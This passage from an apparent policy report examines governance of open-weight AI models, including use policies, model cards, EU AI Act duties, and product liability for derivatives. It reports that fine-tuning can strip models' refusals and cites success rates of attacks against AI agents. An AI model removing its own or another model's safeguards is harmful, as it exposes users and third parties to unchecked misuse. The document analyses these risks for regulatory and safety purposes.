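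Chae and colleagues note, however, that a policy can set shared expectations even where nobody can enforce it in court. An established business has more reason to comply than an anonymous user, because it has a reputation and assets to lose, and its customers may check the terms. Hosting companies can also close accounts, and platforms can remove models.

Platforms have not used that power to remove every model made to evade safeguards. Alibaba's policy forbids attempts to bypass safeguards, yet thousands of models without them were openly available on Hugging Face in July 2026. Not all of these come from Qwen or break a use policy, but with so many available, platform enforcement seems far from strict.

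Use policies therefore mainly constrain builders who intend to follow them. The pharmacy company might give up on Qwen because of an unclear healthcare rule, while a fraudster ignores the policy. This is a reason to write restrictions narrowly and put them where builders will see them, and not to count a use policy as protection against deliberate misuse when deciding whether to publish a model.

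### Support after release

OpenAI doesn't help builders implement or debug gpt-oss models that they run themselves or through another company. It directs questions to the community pages on Hugging Face, reports of bugs in its sample code to GitHub, and problems with other software to that software's maintainers. It also publishes setup guides and works with ROOST on a community where safety staff share advice and test results. If the pharmacy's safety model starts missing overdoses, the company's one engineer has to fix it or pay somebody who can.

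Builders learn of corrections to a model's files only if they check its page again. On its *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page, Meta explains that earlier files had a faulty prompt template, which could leave conflicting instructions about how long the model should reason. Meta fixed the template and asked people who had downloaded the old files to download the new ones.

Old versions can also become harder to find. In its FAQ, Meta answers a question about Llama 3.1 70B disappearing from its download service by recommending Llama 3.3 70B as a replacement. A company that has tested a version should keep its own copy, along with the licence, use policy and model card from the day it downloaded them. These documents also record what the company agreed to, since Alibaba reserves the right to change its policy.

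### What a builder needs to be told

A useful model card would give the pharmacy company four kinds of information:

- **Origin.** The company needs to know the starting model, any merges and any models whose answers the developer used as training data, since refusal habits and errors can come from all of these. OpenAI reports that it made gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss without adding data on biology or computer security. It therefore relied on its earlier worst-case study instead of repeating it. A builder can follow that reasoning and decide whether to accept it.
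- **Safety training.** The card should explain what the model learned to refuse, how it learned this, and whether people or another AI model judged the answers. An AI judge can pass on its own blind spots.
- **Test conditions.** Results depend on the version, the filters and the language. Meta tested Muse Glimmer for common uses together with filters on requests and answers, so those results don't apply to a product without filters. Its ratings for cyberattack and loss-of-control risks come from a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.0, and not from separate tests. The compressed versions lost an average of 0.2% or 1.0% on 15 common benchmarks, but an average like this can't tell the pharmacy how well they refuse harmful requests.
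- **Known failures.** On one test of attacks against AI agents, 28.4% succeeded against Muse Glimmer, compared with 25.6% for Gemma 4 and 40.3% for Qwen3.6. The pharmacy company could use such a figure to decide how tightly to limit what the assistant can order. A general warning about misuse would not help with that decision.

Meta discloses these limits and tells builders to add guardrails and create tests for their own product. Many model cards give less detail. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often contain broad warnings without tests to support them, and developers seldom report how well safeguards withstand tampering.

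### Proposed remedies

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card for open-weight models. The card would describe the starting model, the source of synthetic training data, the stages of safety training, and how the model behaves under direct requests, role-play and gradual persuasion. For each test, the developer would give the number of examples, the date, and who or what judged the answers. The card would also state the least effort needed to bypass the safeguards. Anyone who fine-tunes the model would have to test it again and update or replace the card.

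This would help the pharmacy company compare models, but the form has no specific field for harmless requests that the model refuses. Its medical section covers whether the model avoids giving treatment and prescription instructions, so a model could look better on the form for behaviour that makes it useless to a pharmacist. A field for how the model handles ordinary dose questions would be more informative.

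The form is also long, and critics point out that people often ignore mandatory disclosures such as privacy notices. Chae and colleagues reply that model builders have more technical skill than ordinary consumers. That is true of large companies, but less so of the volunteers and small firms that make many derivatives. A short summary with links to the full results would suit them better. Developers may also report only their best results, so Chae and colleagues recommend outside audits and checks by hosting platforms.

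The second proposal is a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for models. It would include a use policy, require derivatives to describe their changes in a model card, let the original developer end the licence after a serious breach, and make clear that the licence gives no rights to the training data. This would remove the conflict between a permissive licence and a separate policy, but the revised licence would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which forbids restrictions on fields of use. Builders would also have to cover the original developer's legal costs in some disputes over training data.

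Chae and colleagues borrow their use policy from Meta's Llama 4. Other developers would have to edit it first, since it excludes European companies from Llama 4's multimodal models. Better wording would not settle whether copyright covers weights or help a developer detect misuse on a private machine.

A third problem is that documents get separated from models as people copy, compress and rename them. Chae and colleagues suggest storing the main facts in a machine-readable format, adding a digital signature, and having platforms copy the information to each derivative. Users could then check whether somebody had altered the card, but not whether its contents were true. No one has yet shown that better cards, policies or licences reduce misuse. Chae and colleagues propose comparing misuse over time among models with more and less complete documents, but developers who write fuller documents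 may differ from others in many other ways, so it would be hard to isolate the documents' effect.

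## What the law asks of those who modify or deploy a model

Suppose the pharmacy company is in Dublin. Whatever the model's licence allows, the company has duties to its customers and to regulators under EU law, and the original developer has different ones. The two most important laws are the AI Act and a new product liability directive. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for models and for the products people build on them. The directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, covers who has to compensate people injured by a defective product.

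### The original developer's duties under the AI Act

The Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, meaning finished products such as the pharmacy assistant. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks competently. Its provider is whoever develops it and offers it in the EU under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these terms. A free download counts as an offer, even from a company outside Europe, so if Alibaba uploads a model to Hugging Face, Alibaba is the provider.

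The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ operations to train. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, the number of operations is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Each token takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the weights should change. A model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so it qualifies.

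The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what every provider must do:

- keep technical documentation to give to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model information about its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is outside it.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first, second and last of these duties. They still need the copyright policy and the summary, because an open licence reveals little about the training data. To qualify, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and share the model without paying. A ban on commercial use or a limit on the number of users disqualifies a licence. Llama 4's clause about 700 million monthly users therefore rules out the exemption,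 while Apache 2.0 and MIT meet the licence conditions. A provider can place proportionate restrictions on uses that pose serious risks to safety or fundamental rights without losing the exemption.

The exemption can leave the pharmacy company with less information than it would get about a model with a restrictive licence. The provider must still publish the weights, the architecture and information on using the model, including its abilities and limits. But the Commission's list of what builders should receive does not mention how well a model's refusals hold up after fine-tuning. For most models, even a provider that does not qualify for the exemption could apparently comply without testing this.

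The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, whose abilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times as many as in the example above. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, although this last duty does little once the weights are public.

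A provider can try to show that its model doesn't belong in this class, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason. The risk assessment must also continue throughout the model's lifecycle. This is difficult with open weights, because the developer can't see how people use private copies.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also order a provider to recall a model, but a recall cannot remove copies already on private machines.

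### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the AI Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify how much change this takes. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

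Suppose the pharmacy company fine-tunes all 8 billion weights on 100 million tokens, far more than its 5,000 examples contain. This takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁸) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

If the original model took 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³, about 50,000 times what the company used. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold under the guidelines is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², which is still about 7,000 times what the company used. If the original figure is unknown for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵.

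When the modifier trains all the weights, P is the same on both sides of the comparison, so the test depends only on the number of training tokens. The company would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, which would cost about $2.2 million at Thinking Machines' price for Qwen3-8B. The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". Even then, their documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the extra duties for such models.

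The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much safety the modification removes. In Guo and colleagues' tests, 100 ordinary examples were enough to remove most of one model's refusals. Somebody could remove a very capable model's refusals and publish the result while using thousands of times less computing than the one-third threshold. The Commission could still decide that this significantly changed the model's systemic risk, since the threshold is only an indication. But the FAQ mentions only the threshold, and most modifiers will probably rely on it. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

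The guidelines also treat a builder who has done no training as the model's provider if the original developer clearly excludes the EU market and the builder puts the model into a product for sale there anyway. Meta's Llama 4 terms probably don't count as a clear exclusion, since they let companies based outside the EU sell finished products there.

### When the purpose makes a product high-risk

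The pharmacy company is unlikely to become the provider of a general-purpose model, but it is already the provider of an AI system, because it developed the assistant and offers it under its own name. Its duties depend mainly on what the assistant is for. Using the same weights to rank job applicants would make the company the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changed only the prompt, because recruitment is one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

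The other route to high-risk status is existing product law. For instance, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat patients. If the device needs an outside assessment before sale, the AI in it is generally high-risk. An assistant that only finds and repeats leaflet text is probably not a medical device, but one that calculates a dose from a customer's weight and kidney function could well be. The answer about ramipril and ibuprofen is harder to classify because it applies general information to one person's treatment. The company should get advice on this now because medical device law already applies.

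The AI Act's own requirements for high-risk systems come later than lawmakers first planned. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. The main dates are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
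| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market when the relevant high-risk requirements take effect generally has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that regularly replaces or retrains its model may therefore lose this exemption.

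The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document its design and data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that it is accurate and secure. Small companies can use a simplified form for the technical documentation and scale their quality procedures to their size. But they still have to explain how the model behaves, and much of the information they need for this is known only to the original developer.

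The 2026 amendments only partly address this problem. When a builder turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share its documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

A supplier of a component, such as a model, must have a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk product covering the information and access it will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Alibaba might therefore need an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk product on Qwen, including companies it doesn't know about. An Apache licence doesn't promise information or technical access. Publishing standard agreements with the weights might solve this. Otherwise, the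 pharmacy company could be fined for lacking an agreement it has no power to obtain.

### Rules that already apply

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the postponement does not affect the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system. A notice at the start of each conversation would normally be enough. The duty to mark AI-generated content covers text as well as images, so the assistant's answers need a machine-readable mark as far as this is technically feasible. The company can add one because it controls its own server. It must also take steps to help its staff understand AI, but it doesn't have to guarantee that any of them reach a particular level.

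The new ban on abusive images matters more to people who publish or modify image generators. It covers any system intended to produce such images. It also covers a general system that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce them "without requiring significant technical modification" if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The amendments mention possible safeguards such as cleaning the training data, refusal training and filters. They also require providers to respond to reported misuse in a way that is reasonable for the type of release, including open-source releases.

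How strict this is for open-weight developers depends on what counts as a significant technical modification. If training a small LoRA adapter doesn't count, a developer might be breaking the law if an adapter can remove its model's safeguards. If it does count, the developer could publish a model whose refusals are easy to remove and leave the responsibility to whoever removes them. Courts and regulators haven't settled this, because the ban took effect only on 2 December. A person who offers a derivative made to produce such images has no similar defence, since producing them is its intended purpose.

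### Product liability in the EU

Suppose the assistant tells a customer that 12 paracetamol tablets a day are safe, and the customer suffers liver damage. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the customer only has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

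The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December". Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software.

The new directive covers software, whether people download it or use it online. Its introduction, as reproduced by Lexaris, treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers but excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book. The pharmacy company could argue that a wrong dose is information, but the customer could reply that the defect is in the software that produced it. It's also unclear whether a file of weights counts as software when somebody publishes it without a program to run it.

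The pharmacy company is the manufacturer of the assistant and is also liable for defective components it builds in. Whether the customer can claim against anyone else depends on where the defect came from.

| Source of the wrong answer | Who is probably liable |
|---|---|
| The company's safety policy contains the wrong tablet limit | The pharmacy company |
| The safety model misapplies a correct policy | The pharmacy company, and the safety model's maker if it supplied the model commercially |
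| The company's fine-tuning weakened the assistant's warnings | The pharmacy company |
| The downloaded weights already had the defect | The pharmacy company, and the original developer if it supplied them commercially |

In the first case, the maker of a policy-reading model can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the design of the pharmacy's product. Builders who are given control over the rules therefore also take on more of the legal responsibility. The maker's position is weaker in the second case. When a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to prevent it, so missed overdoses could be important evidence against a safety classifier.

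A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This is unlikely to help the pharmacy company in the third case, because Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. A company that tests its finished model may find the defect before a customer does.

### Free software and modified models

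The liability directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. This exemption is meant to avoid hampering research and innovation, according to the text reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. A volunteer who publishes a Polish fine-tune as a hobby is probably outside the directive. If the pharmacy company builds that fine-tune into its assistant, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the fine-tune's defects.

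A free download from a large company is harder to classify, because the directive can count supply as commercial even if nobody pays. Alibaba and Meta, for example, publish free models that may benefit their businesses. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a summary from an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial. Courts will have to decide how closely a free model must be connected to a business for its supply to be commercial.

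Somebody who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes its manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee
- it creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

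Removing a model's refusals clearly meets the second condition. The first is less certain, because a careful original developer will have foreseen the change. OpenAI, for example, tested gpt-oss before release by training it to stop refusing. A modifier could therefore argue that the change was not substantial. That would perversely penalise the original developer for testing thoroughly, and a court might well avoid that result.

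Open licences raise a similar problem. Under the directive, a change is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and Apache 2.0 gives everyone permission to modify the model. A literal reading could make the original developer responsible for anyone's changes. But a court could decide that permission given to everyone isn't consent in the directive's sense.

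A modifier has a defence if the defect is in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. This defence works well for a car with new seats and faulty brakes. In a language model, the same weights affect many kinds of answer, so a change meant to improve tone can also change how the model responds to a message about an overdose. Even a LoRA adapter changes the output of every layer it is attached to. The modifier would need tests of the model before and after the change to show that the defect was already there.

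If an injured person's claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence such as logs and test results. Unless the company proves otherwise, the court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Failing to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements could therefore make it harder for a company to defend itself against a compensation claim.

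If several companies are liable, the customer can claim the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the others under national law. The disclaimers in Apache and MIT licences do not limit the injured customer's claim, but they may make it harder for the pharmacy company to recover money from the original developer.

### The United States and China

American law has no equivalent of the EU's rule on those who modify a model. Injured people mainly rely on state law. To prove negligence, they must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused their injury. A builder that fine-tunes a medical assistant and skips the safety test would be in a weak position, because the danger is well known. Product liability can apply without negligence, but courts have long disagreed about whether software is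 a product.

One prominent case reached a supplier as well as the company that ran the product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used the company's chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability and negligence claims to proceed. The judge also let the mother pursue Google on the theory that it had helped make the underlying language model, a component of the product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was responsible. The model was not open-weight, and Google had close ties to the company.

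An open-weight developer would have stronger defences. Under American law, a component's supplier is normally liable only if the component itself is defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. A developer that only publishes weights takes no part in designing the pharmacy's assistant. It can also argue that fine-tuning substantially changed the model, though some courts hold makers responsible for changes they could foresee. No US court appears to have decided a case about harm from a modified open-weight model.

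A California law in effect since January 2026 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Those who modified a system can still argue that they were not at fault or that their change did not cause the harm. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act mainly covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Chae and colleagues note. The pharmacy's fine-tuning run uses about 20 million times fewer.

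Unlike the EU's one-third test, the California threshold counts the original training and later fine-tuning together. Someone who makes a small change to a model already above the threshold may therefore need legal advice about whether the law applies to them. The law's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply only to those who offer a service to the public. A company that ran the pharmacy assistant for customers in Shanghai would be responsible for its output, even if another organisation had trained the model. In 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, also told service providers to use only base models registered with the authorities. This could rule out a model even if the builder complied with its licence.

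Tse and colleagues report that TC260 has also made recommendations specifically for open-source AI, calling on developers and open-source communities to strengthen their rules on disclosing risks, prohibited uses and security duties. The recommendations are advisory and don't make the original developer liable for every derivative. According to Bengio and colleagues, most risk management for advanced AI was still voluntary worldwide in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

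### Duties and control

The pharmacy company has many duties for a small firm, but it controls most of what they require.

| The pharmacy company's duty in the EU | What it can control | What it can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Tell customers that they are talking to AI, and mark the output | The website and the server | What happens to text after a customer copies it |
| Protect customers' health data | Where the model runs, what the logs contain and who can read them | What customers choose to type |
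| Compensate people injured by a defective assistant | The prompt, leaflets, safety policy, order limits and tests | Flaws from pretraining that its tests don't reveal |
| Meet the high-risk rules, if the assistant is a medical device | Its own documentation, testing and human oversight | Whether the original developer supplies the missing information |

The original developer knows more about the model but loses control of it on release.

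| The original developer's duty in the EU | What it can control | What it can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Have a copyright policy and publish a training summary | The training data and the summary | Data that a modifier adds |
| Inform builders, unless exempt | The model card and technical documents | Whether documents stay with copies and derivatives |
| Assess and reduce systemic risk, if the model has it | Tests before release, and whether to release | Use of private copies |
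| Compensate people injured by defective weights, if it supplied them commercially | Known defects at release, and corrected versions | Whether builders install the corrections |

### Who should pay for harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. With open-weight models, who that is depends on the defect. A pharmacist can correct a wrong tablet limit in a few minutes, while the original developer has no way of knowing about it. But suppose a safety model misclassifies a Welsh phrase for suicide, and its developer can fix this once for €200,000. That is less than a tenth of the €2.5 million that 500 builders would spend if each paid €5,000 to find the problem and work around it.

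The cheapest solution may need both the developer and the builder, because builders have to install the developer's correction. A rule that made only the developer pay would give builders little reason to do so. The EU directive partly addresses this by keeping a manufacturer liable if it can update its product but leaves out an update needed for safety. The pharmacy company would therefore have to watch for corrected versions of its model as well as changes to its leaflets.

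Small builders may be unable to pay for serious harm. Suppose the pharmacy company has €500,000 in assets, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its assistant will cause €5 million of harm. The expected harm is €5,000 a year, but the company's expected payment is only €500, because it can't lose more than it has. A precaution that removed the risk for €2,000 a year would be worthwhile for society but not for the company. If the harm occurred, the injured people would recover at most a tenth of their losses.

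Compulsory insurance would help with both problems. The insurer would pay claims that the company couldn't, and it could charge less to companies that test their models and limit what the assistant can order. The EU directive doesn't require such insurance, but it does allow a small software supplier to agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer won't recover money from the supplier. This could help a small company that makes a safety classifier, but not the pharmacy company, which is the manufacturer that the customer will sue first.

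Making original developers pay for all harm would give injured people a defendant with more money, but it would make developers responsible for prompts they didn't write and changes they couldn't prevent. Some might withhold models as a result. Meta's exclusion of European companies from Llama 4's multimodal models suggests that legal risk can affect release decisions. A fairer rule would make original developers liable for defects present at release that builders couldn't reasonably have found. The directive comes close to this for commercial suppliers, provided courts don't treat an open licence as consent to every change.

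Some people would still have nobody to sue. If a person runs a hobbyist's modified model at home and follows its dangerous advice, the hobbyist is probably exempt and the original developer can blame the modification. A victim of fraud may never find out who ran the model, and the directive doesn't cover money lost to a scam. For injuries it does cover, the directive lets member states compensate people when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public money. A levy on commercial model developers could pay for this, but careful developers would subsidise careless ones unless the levy depended on how well each model's safeguards performed in independent tests.
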